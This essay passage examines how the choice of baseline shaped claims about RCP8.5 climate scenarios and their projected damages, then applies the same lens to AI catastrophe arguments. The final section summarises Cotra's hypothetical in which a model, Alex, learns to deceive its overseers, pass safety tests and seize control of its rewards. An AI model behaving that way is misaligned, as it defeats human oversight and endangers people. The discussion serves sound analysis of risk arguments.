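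Even the high scenario requires more than repealing climate laws. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that countries stop cooperating on the environment, take a renewed interest in fossil fuels and develop little low-emission technology. They suggest that local opposition to wind farms might erode support for the energy transition, or that shortages of materials for turbines and batteries might stop renewables from getting cheaper. They state that the scenario is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

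Some critics think the high scenario is still too high. According to AEI's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, Jean-François Lamarque, a climate scientist who commented on the draft, objected that the designers had again produced something close to RCP8.5. Pielke puts the April version at 6.7 watts per square metre, above the limit of about 6 that he and his co-authors found plausible. He also calls its population assumptions "ridiculous".

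### Whether the paper also rejected SSP3-7.0

Pielke said in April that the new framework had eliminated SSP3-7.0 along with RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. In July he wrote that the designers had concluded all three were "implausible". SSP3-7.0 was the second-highest scenario in common use, and the many studies based on it would be harder to defend if its designers had rejected it.

They dropped it from the set but did not call it implausible. The sentence about implausible emissions names only SSP5-8.5. The paper lists SSP5-8.5, RCP8.5 and, at the low end, SSP1-1.9 as scenarios whose plausibility critics had questioned.

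Pielke's reading is still a fair inference, because the designers set out to make the high scenario "as high as plausible" and SSP3-7.0 lies above it. But the gap was small in April, when Pielke calculated that the high scenario emitted only 9% less fossil carbon dioxide by 2100 than SSP3-7.0 and ended up 0.2°C cooler. Such a small difference is weak evidence that one scenario is plausible and the other is not, especially since the designers accepted that the real future might fall outside their range.

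The final emissions figures strengthened the inference. The April paper had used illustrative placeholders, which the designers replaced in July with results from the integrated assessment models. By Pielke's count, this lowered total fossil carbon dioxide emissions to 2100 by 21% in the high scenario, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes, and by 18% in the medium one, from 3,098 to 2,528 billion tonnes. The high scenario now has less than half the fossil emissions of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather, who also counts emissions from land use, puts the high scenario's total at about three-quarters of that in SSP3-7.0.

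However, the projected warming hardly changed. The high scenario's median was about 3.3°C with both the placeholder and the final emissions. Warming also depends on land use, methane and air pollution, so a large cut in fossil carbon dioxide emissions need not produce an equally large change in temperature.

### The quarrel over 2150

A new dispute began in September 2026 over what happens to the high scenario after 2100. The journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather wrote in the *New York Times* that the warming once described as a worst case "remains very much on the table". Pielke replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026), accusing them of bringing RCP8.5 back by moving the end date from 2100 to 2150.

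The arithmetic behind his complaint is roughly right. Emissions in the high scenario total about 3,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. Another fifty years at 55 billion tonnes a year would bring the total to almost 6,600 billion, not far below the total in SSP5-8.5 by 2100. Hausfather himself had written in May, with two colleagues, that by 2150 warming in the high scenario would roughly match warming in RCP8.5.

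Pielke's main objection is that nobody modelled the later emissions as a plausible future. He is right about this too. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that the paths after 2100 are "decoupled" from the integrated assessment models, because society becomes too uncertain to model that far ahead. They drew simple curves so that scientists could study slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets, and checked them only against physical limits such as the amount of fossil fuel in the ground. In the high scenario, emissions level off slightly above their 2100 level by 2120 and stay there until 2180. (Pielke describes them as still rising in 2150, which does not match the published design.)

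The medium scenario keeps current policies only until 2100, when emissions begin a stylised decline. This is a problem for the op-ed's claim that "current policies" gave about a 25% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. The op-ed also called the new results "forecasts", although the scenarios' designers had assigned them no probabilities.

Hausfather was more careful about the high scenario, making his statements conditional on "a world of policy reversal and active support for fossil fuel burning". Pielke quotes him as giving a 70% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 in that world and a 30% chance of passing 5°C. In his own analysis, published three weeks earlier, Hausfather had put the chances at about 60% and 20%.

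It is reasonable to tell people that the planet will not stop warming in 2100. Emissions above zero keep raising the temperature, and some children born in the 2060s and 2070s will be alive in 2150. Readers repeat the old mistake only if they forget the date and the condition and expect about 5°C of warming this century. The phrase "very much on the table" is vague enough to encourage that.

### "Averted" or "never plausible"

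Both sides now agree that RCP8.5 will not happen and was never the most likely future. They disagree about whether it was a real possibility in 2011.

In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster argue that the world has moved away from a dangerous path. When RCP8.5 came out, global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous ten years and coal use by nearly 50%. Clean energy was expensive, and few people thought it far-fetched that fossil fuel use would keep growing until 2100. Since then, solar power, wind power and batteries have become cheap, coal use has levelled off, and global spending on the energy transition has passed $2 trillion a year.

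They concede to the critics, however, that RCP8.5 was unlikely even in a world that ignored climate change, and that a tripling of emissions by 2100 "may never have been particularly plausible". They believe the world has avoided a future in which emissions doubled. Smith made the bolder claim to McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

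Hausfather and colleagues also estimate how much of the apparent improvement is real. The no-policy baselines in the IPCC's most recent database lead to about 3.5°C of warming on average, compared with 2.8°C in the placeholder version of the medium scenario. The researchers attribute the 0.7°C difference to progress in policy and technology. RCP8.5 was about 1.7°C above the medium scenario. Even for scientists who believe in the progress, then, the remaining 1°C, or about three-fifths of the apparent improvement, comes from having started with a baseline the world was probably not heading for.

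Two other estimates support a starting point of around 3.5°C. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the IEA published a baseline of 3.5°C, and the research project Climate Action Tracker published a baseline of 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for policies in force has since fallen to 2.6°C.

The 0.7°C figure is still uncertain. The true counterfactual is unknowable, according to the figure's source, and an average of published scenarios is not a probability-weighted forecast. The modellers who wrote those scenarios may have shared the assumptions about coal and economic growth that made RCP8.5 too high, in which case 3.5°C is also too high. But the database dates from 2022 and already includes some of the fall in clean energy costs, which would make the estimate of progress too low.

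Pielke does not think that cheap renewables or climate policy made the high scenarios implausible. In *No, RCP8.5 did not become implausible because of climate policy* (2026), a post of his that C C shared on a forum, he says that this story of progress would be "incredibly convenient" for climate scientists because it spares them from admitting that the scenario was flawed. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

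Liebreich offers more evidence. He says that RCP8.5 extended China's coal boom of the early 2000s over a century, and that the boom's end was foreseeable before the scenario existed. In 2006 the Chinese government set a target to cut energy use per unit of output by 20% in five years.

This argument has two problems. First, global emissions stayed close to RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, so the turn did not yet show in the totals when the scenario came out. Second, an energy-saving target is a government policy, so if it ended the coal boom, a world without such policies might have burned a lot more coal. That is closer to what Hausfather and colleagues believe.

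Liebreich also quotes Jim Skea, now the chair of the IPCC, who said in 2021 that RCP8.5 would require governments to reverse their recent policies and dismantle existing wind turbines. But Skea was describing how far the world had moved by 2021, so his remark isn't evidence that the scenario looked unrealistic in 2011. It also implies that policy and wind turbines contributed to the change.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

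The most direct test would be to rerun the energy models starting from 2011, without climate policy and using only what people knew then about population, economic growth, fuel supplies and technology. If a fair share of the runs came near 8.5 watts per square metre, the scenario was a real possibility. If modellers could reach that level only by choosing an extreme value for almost every input, Pielke and Liebreich would have the better case. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that alternative-history scenarios would be scientifically interesting, but they left them out of their own set.

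Another test is to work out how much each of the four quantities in the equation above contributed to the shortfall in emissions. Lower population or income than projected would count against the scenario. A fall in carbon dioxide per unit of energy would fit the "averted" account better, particularly if it were largest in countries that had subsidised renewables or taxed carbon. The finding that the baselines projected too much economic growth therefore supports Pielke and Liebreich on at least part of the shortfall.

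Someone would then have to decide how much of the fall in solar prices to credit to policy. Hausfather and colleagues point out that Bell Labs and the US Department of Energy developed the technology between the 1950s and the 1970s, that German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s paid for the first large installations, and that Chinese investment later brought prices down further. Without all this, solar panels would be more expensive today, but that alone would not make people burn five times as much coal. Nuclear power and gas would have competed with coal, efficiency and slower growth would have reduced demand for it, and its price would have risen as the easiest deposits ran out.

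The evidence so far supports the more modest version of the "averted" account. In 2011, a world without climate policy was probably heading for about 3.5°C of warming, and cheap clean energy and policy have since lowered that. There is much less evidence for Smith's claim about RCP8.5 itself. Emissions had followed the scenario for a few years, but that cannot show that they would have followed it for ninety more. Liebreich's claim that the scenario failed any test of plausibility from the start also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has run the test that would show it.

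Whether RCP8.5 was ever realistic affects how people should judge the warnings that used it. If the scenario was a real danger that the world avoided, the warnings may have helped to prevent it, and it would be unfair to fault them because the disaster didn't happen. If it was never plausible, the warnings were mistaken from the start, even if they had useful effects. The predicted disaster doesn't happen in either case, so its absence can't show which account is true. The scenario's retirement can't show this either, although McSweeney and colleagues report that President Trump presented it as an admission that the projections were wrong.

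Even if the danger was real, that doesn't show that RCP8.5 helped avert it. The German and Japanese subsidies and China's 2006 target all came before the scenario was published in 2011, so warnings based on it cannot have caused them, although earlier climate warnings might have. Hausfather and colleagues find it hard to isolate the effect even of the Paris Agreement, and expect that clean energy would have kept getting cheaper without it. If instead the scenario was never plausible, its users could have found that out without waiting for the emissions data. Riahi and colleagues had published the tenfold growth in coal in 2011, and anyone using the scenario could have looked it up and asked an energy analyst whether it made sense.

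## How the choice of baseline changes the projected harm

Economists credit a climate policy with the harm it prevents, so they have to estimate how much harm there would be without it:

benefit of a policy = harm under the baseline − harm under the policy

Only the second term depends on the policy, so switching to a hotter baseline raises the estimated benefit of every policy, even if the analyst has learned nothing new about any of them.

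### A worked example

A damage function is a formula that converts warming into lost income. Suppose, for illustration, that the world loses 0.3% of its income times the square of the warming in degrees. As in many damage functions, harm then grows faster than temperature.

A policy that holds warming to 2.0°C leaves the world with a loss of 1.2% of income. If warming would otherwise have reached 4.5°C, the loss would have been 6.1%, so the policy saves about 4.9 points of income. Against a baseline of 2.7°C, where the loss is 2.2%, the same policy saves about 1.0 point, or about a fifth as much.

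The figure of 0.3% has no effect on that ratio, because it cancels out:

(4.5² − 2.0²) / (2.7² − 2.0²) = 16.25 / 3.29 ≈ 4.9

How much the baseline matters depends on the shape of the damage function. The high baseline would make the policy look 3.6 times as valuable if harm rose in a straight line with temperature, and 7.1 times as valuable if harm rose with the cube of temperature. People who expect climate damage to accelerate steeply therefore have the most reason to be careful about the baseline.

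An error of this size can reverse a decision. A policy that costs 2% of income is worth adopting if it saves 4.9 points, but not if it saves only 1.0. In practice, the high baseline also inflates the policy's estimated cost, since limiting warming to 2.0°C takes far more effort from 4.5°C than from 2.7°C, but the two errors may not cancel.

The error is smaller for small measures. A measure that lowers warming by 0.1°C saves 0.27 points of income if the world is heading for 4.5°C, about 1.7 times the 0.16 points it saves if the world is heading for 2.7°C. The baseline matters most in broad comparisons between acting and not acting, and researchers often used RCP8.5 for these.

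### Damage estimates for the United States

The Fourth National Climate Assessment, which thirteen US federal agencies published in 2018, relied heavily on a comparison between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. Many of its numbers came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Multi-Model Framework for Quantitative Sectoral Impacts Analysis* (2017) ran both pathways through five climate models and used the results in 25 analyses of health, roads, farming and other sectors.

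One analysis projected deaths from extreme heat and cold in 49 cities with about a third of the country's population. Under RCP8.5, there would be 9,300 deaths a year by 2090. Under RCP4.5, there would be over 5,400 fewer, a reduction of nearly 60%. By 2050 the difference would be only about 800 deaths a year, or 24%, because the two pathways take decades to separate.

RCP4.5 is now close to where existing policies lead. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) cites the IPCC's range of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 for RCP4.5's successor, SSP2-4.5, which is only slightly below Hausfather's range for frozen policies. A current-policies baseline therefore already excludes most of the 5,400 deaths, so they shouldn't be counted as lives that new climate policy could save. Either past policy and cheap clean energy prevented them or they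 were never likely. New policy can still reduce the 3,900 or so deaths that remain in the projection.

EPA itself did not make this mistake. It called RCP8.5 a high-end scenario and RCP4.5 a low-end one, said that neither represented any particular policy, and warned that its results were not a cost-benefit assessment. The Assessment's health chapter, *Human Health* (Ebi, Balbus and colleagues, 2018), went a little further. It said that cutting emissions could bring health benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century, and that health costs would be about 50% lower under RCP4.5 than under RCP8.5. A reader could easily take that whole difference as the benefit of acting.

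The two pathways can also assume different population sizes, which changes how many people could be harmed. The US Global Change Research Program, which oversaw the Assessment, explained in its guide for readers that RCP8.5 is generally associated with higher population growth and less innovation, and RCP4.5 with lower population growth and more innovation. The program added that it had not evaluated whether these assumptions were feasible.

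The difference in population can be very large. EPA's *ICLUS v2.1 land use projections for the Fourth National Climate Assessment (SSP5)* gives a US population of more than 730 million in 2100, under the fossil-fuelled storyline that SSP5-8.5 also uses. EPA's *ICLUS v2.1 land use projections for the Fourth National Climate Assessment (SSP2)* gives 455 million, under a storyline in which past trends continue. At the same temperature and death rate, the larger population would have 60% more heat deaths, so it's worth checking whether an estimate uses the same population for both pathways.

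Assumptions about adaptation can change the projected harm even more than the choice of emissions pathway. EPA estimated that repairing roads after climate damage would cost $230 billion through 2100 under RCP8.5 and $150 billion under RCP4.5, so the lower pathway saves $80 billion. Protecting the roads in advance would cut the cost by more than 75% under either pathway. Under RCP8.5, that saves over $170 billion, about twice as much as moving to the lower pathway. The $230 billion figure assumes that road agencies spend the rest of the century repairing damage they could have anticipated. It is a no-response baseline, like the one in the Imperial College epidemic model, though for roads the response would have to come mostly from governments.

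### A damage function that does not depend on the scenario

*Estimating economic damage from climate change in the United States* (Hsiang, Kopp and colleagues, 2017) instead started from studies of how past weather had affected farming, deaths, crime, work and electricity use, and added models of energy supply and coastal storms. It then projected daily weather for each of 3,143 counties under RCP2.6, RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, and calculated the losses, mainly for 2080 to 2099. It kept the population and economy at their 2012 size and location, so a larger population in one pathway could not distort the comparison.

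In the abstract, Hsiang and colleagues call RCP8.5 "business-as-usual emissions". Under that pathway, the poorest third of counties lose between 2.0% and 19.6% of their income (a 90% range), while the richest third see anything from a gain of 1.2% to a loss of 6.8%. In the body of the paper, they describe RCP8.5 more cautiously, as a trajectory consistent with fossil-fuel-intensive growth. Far more people read abstracts than papers, so the looser description probably reached more people.

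The more durable result is their damage function for the whole country:

loss (% of US GDP) = 0.283*T* + 0.146*T*²

Here *T* is global warming since 1981–2010, a period about 0.6°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The formula gives annual losses of 3.32% of GDP at 4.5°C, 1.24% at 2.7°C and 0.68% at 2.0°C, the three temperatures in the worked example. The policy saves 2.64 percentage points against the high baseline and 0.56 against the low one. These savings are smaller than in the invented example, but the saving against the high baseline is still nearly five times the saving against the low one.

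Because the formula takes a temperature as its input, anyone can use it with a different emissions scenario. The retirement of RCP8.5 affects the paper's figures for poor counties, but it doesn't invalidate the damage function. The function still has considerable uncertainty. At 4°C above the 1981–2010 average, Hsiang and colleagues estimate damage of 1.5% to 5.6% of GDP, and they left out several kinds of harm, such as lost biodiversity, because they found no suitable studies.

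Other researchers have also organised their results by temperature. *A temperature binning approach for multi-sector climate impact analysis* estimates US damages in nine sectors at each whole degree of national warming up to 6°C, assuming the population and economy of 2010. A reader who finds RCP8.5 implausible can use the estimates for lower levels of warming.

Moving away from RCP8.5 does not always lower the projected damage. *Advancing the estimation of future climate impacts within the United States* replaced the usual few pathways with 10,000 combinations of emissions, population and income. It projected average damage of $2.9 trillion a year by 2090, with a 95% range from $510 billion to $12 trillion. That average is about ten times the sum of EPA's 2017 estimates for lost wages ($160 billion) and coastal property ($120 billion) under RCP8.5, which were two of its three most costly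 sectors. The totals aren't comparable, because the later one covers more kinds of harm and most of it comes from damage to health.

### Why a moderate emissions path can end hot

Warming depends on climate sensitivity as well as emissions. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C and its likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If sensitivity were 4.5°C, doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would cause as much warming as multiplying it by 2.8 would at a sensitivity of 3°C. Moderate emissions could then produce the temperatures people had associated with a coal-heavy world.

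Kemp and colleagues put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18%, which looks high. The IPCC rates a value between 2.5 and 4°C as "likely", which leaves at most a 34% chance of a value outside that range. The 18% figure would put more than half of that chance above 4.5°C. The argument still works with a lower number, since even a 5% chance would matter if the consequences were bad enough.

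Carbon feedbacks, which were one reason for exploring high forcing, could have the same effect. Permafrost can thaw and release greenhouse gases, parts of the Amazon can dry out and burn, and oceans and forests can absorb less of our emissions. Kemp and colleagues warn that some of these changes may be abrupt, and that crossing one threshold could make others easier to cross. They also cite simulations in which low clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide concentrations and add about 8°C of warming, though they describe such effects as largely speculative.

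They support their claim that scenarios overlap by noting that the hottest quarter of model results for SSP3-7.0 is substantially warmer than the coolest quarter for SSP5-8.5. The overlap is real, but SSP3-7.0 is a poor example of moderate emissions, although they call it "middle-of-the-road" in that passage. Hausfather's range for frozen policies is better evidence because it reaches 3.9°C in 2100 with emissions no higher than in the medium scenario.

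Unlikely outcomes can also account for a large part of the expected harm. If current policies give a 90% chance of 2.7°C and a 10% chance of 4.5°C, the expected loss under the illustrative damage function is about 2.6% of income, and the 4.5°C outcome accounts for roughly a quarter of it. If 4.5°C would cause famines and wars and cost 30% of income instead of 6%, the expected loss rises to about 5%, and the 10% chance of 4.5°C accounts for 60% of it.

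The size of this effect depends on how bad 4.5°C would be, which nobody knows. Hsiang and colleagues based most of their damage function on how Americans responded to past weather, so it can't capture an unprecedented social breakdown. This is the strongest reason to study extreme warming directly, because extending only what has already been measured leaves out the outcomes that might matter most.

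Kemp and colleagues also give practical reasons for studying worst cases. Some rules for making decisions under uncertainty compare policies by their worst outcomes. Governments deciding whether to reflect sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere need to know how bad unchecked warming could get and what would happen if the spraying suddenly stopped. Research on nuclear winter in the 1980s helped build support for disarmament without anyone claiming that nuclear war was the expected future.

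An unusually sensitive climate will be hotter with the policy as well as without it, so the possibility of high sensitivity does not make a high-emissions scenario the right baseline. If warming turns out 50% greater than expected for any given emissions, the baseline rises from 2.7°C to about 4.05°C, but the policy that would have held warming to 2.0°C now leads to 3.0°C. With the illustrative function, the policy's benefit rises from 1.0 point to 2.2. This large increase is a good argument for acting, but the benefit is still less than half the 4.9 points given by comparing a 4.5°C baseline with an unchanged 2.0°C.

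### The exchange over *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues wrote that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more. Text searches showed that IPCC reports covered these temperatures less than their likelihood warranted. Burgess and colleagues agreed that people should study catastrophic outcomes but denied that scientists were neglecting them. They replied that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts.

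Both findings can be true because they measure different things. An agronomist can use RCP8.5 to estimate maize yields without asking what happens to a country whose harvest fails several years running. There could be thousands of studies like that and still very little research on famine, war or state collapse. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) respond similarly in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure how much attention extreme risks receive.

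Burgess and colleagues also argue that the plausible future is much less dire. For the warming range of SSP2-4.5, they cite damages of about 2% to 15% of world GDP in 2100. Even in the most pessimistic economic storyline, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. If income doubled and warming reduced it by 15%, people would still be 70% richer than today. But this reassurance depends on the damage estimates being roughly right, and Kemp and colleagues reject them as a basis for managing risk because of flaws in the underlying models.

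Some people prefer to treat climate policy as insurance. A household insures against fire without expecting one, so on this view 5°C of warming can be worth insuring against even if it is unlikely. But the household also wants to know how likely a fire is before it decides what premium to pay. If the insurer describes a fire as business as usual, the household will pay too much.

Kemp and colleagues illustrate the risk with five layers: emissions, the response of the climate, its impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe. They add that the layers are not independent, which they seem to think makes the result worse. But if each layer has a 1% chance of failure, the total can't exceed 5%, and it could be as low as 1% if the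 failures tend to happen together. The 1% is also an assumption, and if it were 0.1%, the total would be about 0.5%. The calculation is useful for showing that small risks add up, but it doesn't estimate the actual risk.

The two groups disagreed less about the scenarios than their exchange suggests. Kemp and colleagues conceded in their reply that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 appear unlikely. Their original article had cited a finding that faster economic growth could make the RCP8.5 scenario 35% more likely, but a small probability would still be small after that increase. For example, a 2% chance would become 2.7%.

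### Defeatism

Critics of RCP8.5 often say that it encourages defeatism, because people who believe that 5°C of warming is coming will conclude that nothing they do matters. Hausfather and Peters had a similar worry about the Paris goals in 2020. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Burgess and colleagues suggest that climate catastrophism "may be contributing to the youth mental health crisis". They cite an international survey of young people in which 45% said thoughts about climate change negatively affected their daily lives, and 40% said they were hesitant to have children. But the survey did not separate the effect of exaggerated scenarios from the effects of accurate ones or of floods and fires the respondents had seen themselves. It also measured distress, which may lead people to campaign harder instead of giving up.

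Kemp and colleagues reply that ignoring extreme risks, or speculating wildly about them, would cause more distress than informed discussion. They offer no data for this either. An experiment could test both claims by showing two groups the same projection, labelled "worst case" for one and "business as usual" for the other, and asking how much each group would be willing to do about it.

Burgess and colleagues also worry about what frightened governments might do. They point to the population scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues answer that knowledge of extreme risks need not lead to repression, and cite the disarmament movement again. Both outcomes have happened, so these examples don't show which one an overstated climate scenario makes more likely.

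### How opponents used the mistake

The political use of the mistake is much easier to document. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, a set of plans for a second Trump administration. McSweeney and colleagues recount that the plans included a "day-one" priority to stop the EPA from using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5".

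President Trump's May 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", cited the use of RCP8.5 as one example of how the previous administration had used science in a "highly misleading" way. The text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) describes RCP8.5 as a worst case that assumes more coal use than estimates of recoverable reserves allow, and adds that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

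That last point was correct, and climate scientists had been making it for years, but it was weaker as a criticism of federal agencies. USGCRP had told its authors to call RCP8.5 "a higher scenario" in the National Climate Assessment, which doesn't imply that it was likely, and EPA had said that its estimates were not definitive predictions. It would have been fairer to criticize the agencies for basing so many of their comparisons on this scenario without asking whether its assumptions were feasible.

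A year later, after the new scenarios came out, Trump dropped the qualifications. On 16 May 2026 he posted "good riddance" on his social media site and claimed the United Nations' top climate committee had just admitted its projections were wrong. The *New York Post*, Fox News and other right-leaning outlets repeated the story, and several added further errors.

McSweeney and colleagues published a factcheck three days later. The committee was presumably the IPCC, which had made no such admission. The IPCC confirmed in a statement that it does not own any of the scenarios it assesses. Van Vuuren told the factcheckers that the world was still on course for 2.5 to 3°C of warming.

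The factcheck is right on all these points. It is less persuasive when it says that calling the projections "wrong" misunderstands them because scenarios are not forecasts. The designers of RCP8.5 did not mean it as a forecast. But many researchers had called it business as usual, including Hsiang and colleagues in the abstract of a prominent paper, and readers who believed them were given something very like a forecast. The mislabelling damaged scientists' credibility mainly because the accurate defence, that nobody should have read RCP8.5 as a prediction, now sounds like an excuse.

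Trump's conclusion still doesn't follow, because the expected harm is substantial even after the baseline is corrected. With the damage function from Hsiang and colleagues, warming of 2.9°C would cost the United States about 1.4% of GDP a year. EPA still projected thousands of extra deaths a year in 49 cities under its lower pathway.

Better labelling also probably would not have changed his mind. When a reporter asked him about the findings of the National Climate Assessment after its release in 2018, he said, "I don't believe it," according to VOA. He did not mention RCP8.5 or coal reserves.

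## What AI catastrophe arguments assume about a world that does not act

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from about 0.01% to over 90%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from the choice of baseline. Some authors assume that companies will race to develop AI and fix only the faults they can see. Others expect researchers, companies and governments to notice the danger and deal with it.

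### Cotra's three assumptions

The AI risk researcher Cotra states her baseline unusually clearly in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). By "transformative AI" she means AI that speeds up science and technology enough to bring about a very different world. She asks what would happen if companies built it in the most straightforward way she can imagine, and argues that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold.

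"Racing forward" means that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined. This assumes that the companies do not restrain themselves and, by implication, that no government could make them stop. Cotra says many safety researchers hope that companies will slow down once they reach a dangerous level of capability. She is less optimistic, because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to continue, and everyone else to feel some pressure to reach that level first.

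"HFDT scales far" is an assumption about technology, where HFDT stands for human feedback on diverse tasks. A company first trains a model to predict text and other data, and to imitate what people do at a computer. It then sets the model many different tasks, such as solving maths problems, writing software and giving business advice, and rewards it for results that people rate highly or that score well automatically. Training adjusts the model so that it earns more reward. Cotra assumes that this method, with bigger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce a model that can do frontier science by itself. The assumption holds the training method fixed, so it leaves out safer methods that researchers might develop in the meantime, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its actions.

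Under "naive safety effort", companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. When engineers catch the model lying or breaking rules, they penalise the behaviour, add similar cases to the training data, and retrain and retest the model. Cotra expects this to remove the bad behaviour that people can understand and test for.

She then tells a story in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Alex develops a detailed understanding of its training and the people who judge its work. Those people make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets a higher reward by deceiving them than by being honest. When Magma penalises the deceptions it discovers, Alex learns to avoid the kind Magma can discover. By the time Magma deploys Alex, Alex passes every safety test.

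Magma then runs hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex as researchers. The copies work much faster than people and improve the technology they run on, until nobody at Magma can follow what they are doing. At that point, Alex could get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by doing what people want. Cotra thinks Alex would probably seek control even if its training had given it some other goal, because most goals are easier to pursue when nobody can interfere. If Magma penalises a failed early attempt, the penalty favours waiting for a better opportunity.

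In this story, Magma responds whenever it sees a problem, but with the cheapest fix available. Customers won't pay for a model that insults them or deletes their code, so companies have commercial reasons to fix those faults. They have much less reason to guard against a takeover that nobody has seen. Cotra's baseline therefore includes a spontaneous response, which she argues would miss the danger, whereas the Imperial College epidemic model assumed that people would not react at all.

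Cotra's argument depends on how visible the danger is. People in an epidemic can see the hospitals filling up, but she expects the evidence about AI to stay ambiguous. If testers stop finding bad behaviour, optimists can say that the training worked, and pessimists can say that the model has learned to pass tests.

Cotra does not mean any of this as a forecast. She makes the assumptions about racing and safety effort "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. In her experience, conversations about takeover tend to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, so she sets that question aside. She calls the exact story very unlikely and expects slower progress, with more specialised models that companies keep training over years of use.

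But she also writes that the racing assumption might prove accurate, and that if it does, the safety assumption might too, because the least cautious companies would be in the lead. So although her scenario is closest to a no-policy baseline with most of the spontaneous response removed, she doesn't treat it as a pure counterfactual.

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". He compares assuming no countermeasures to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up. The comparison is fair, but quoting him without the words in parentheses turns his scenario into a forecast, because "disaster is likely by default" sounds like a statement about where the ship will end up.

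A reader could also accept all three of Cotra's assumptions and still doubt her conclusion. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on alignment and safety, gave one reason for doubt in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He agreed that companies could easily train models to be deceptive by accident, but he expects them to train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, not a year. Such training would naturally produce a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of the week. A model would need much longer-term goals to want to take over the world.

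Shah conceded that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and said he works on the problem because it is plausible. Here he and Cotra disagree about whether this kind of training produces long-term goals. More careful companies or stricter governments would not settle that question, because it concerns how great the risk would be if her scenario happened, not how likely the scenario is.

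### A condition about how people build it

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything remotely like current techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim holds fixed the methods used to build the system and leaves open what people do beforehand. If governments agreed a ban or companies lost interest, nobody would build the system, but that would not show the claim was wrong. In the same way, a climate scientist can be right about what 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing would do to the planet, whether or not forcing ever reaches that level.

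They think, however, that no response can help once somebody has built the system. Their warning also applies to a company that spends heavily on safety, if its methods still resemble today's. They are therefore much more pessimistic than Cotra, who thinks specific countermeasures could prevent a takeover and says avoiding one may not be extremely difficult.

This claim does not fit any of the four kinds of future because it describes an event rather than the state of the world around it. It implies a risk close to 100% if such a system is built. Someone who fully accepts the claim but thinks there is an even chance that governments will stop anyone from building one should put the overall risk from this source at about 50%.

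The condition is also vague. AI methods change every year, and "anything remotely like" doesn't make clear how different a new method must be to fall outside the claim. If somebody built a superintelligence with partly new methods and it proved safe, people could argue over whether the claim had applied to it.

The comments on *The Problem*, an online post setting out MIRI's view, include a reason for leaving out human responses. One question was whether it would matter if researchers had about three years to work with near-human systems before superintelligence arrived. One answer was that this makes the analysis far more complicated, and that takeover then looks three times less likely. The reply was that nobody can be very confident in a model of that period, and that a similar intuition leads MIRI to talk about "default outcomes".

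That is a reasonable motive, and climate scientists had a similar one for refusing to put probabilities on emissions a century ahead. But leaving something out because it is hard to predict has the same effect on the result as assuming it won't happen. If the first commenter is right about the factor of three, a risk of 90% would fall to 30%.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he accepts Yudkowsky's arguments as reasons why misaligned goals are plausible, but doesn't see how Yudkowsky gets from "plausible" to "extremely likely".

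### One missing regulator

In late 2025, Shapira hosted a debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, on whether to ban superintelligence. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a figure that depended on a political condition.

Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to persuade independent experts that the harms were acceptably small. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. If the US continued without such a rule, so that a company could legally launch superintelligence and worry about lawsuits later, he thought it was "definitely over 90% that we lose control".

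Tegmark's figure is a current-policies estimate, because Shapira had introduced the topic by asking how things would go on "cruise control", with little more policy than governments had already made. But Tegmark didn't say whether the figure allows for the chance that companies hold back voluntarily or that nobody manages to build superintelligence. If it doesn't, it is the risk given that somebody launches such a system, and the overall risk is lower.

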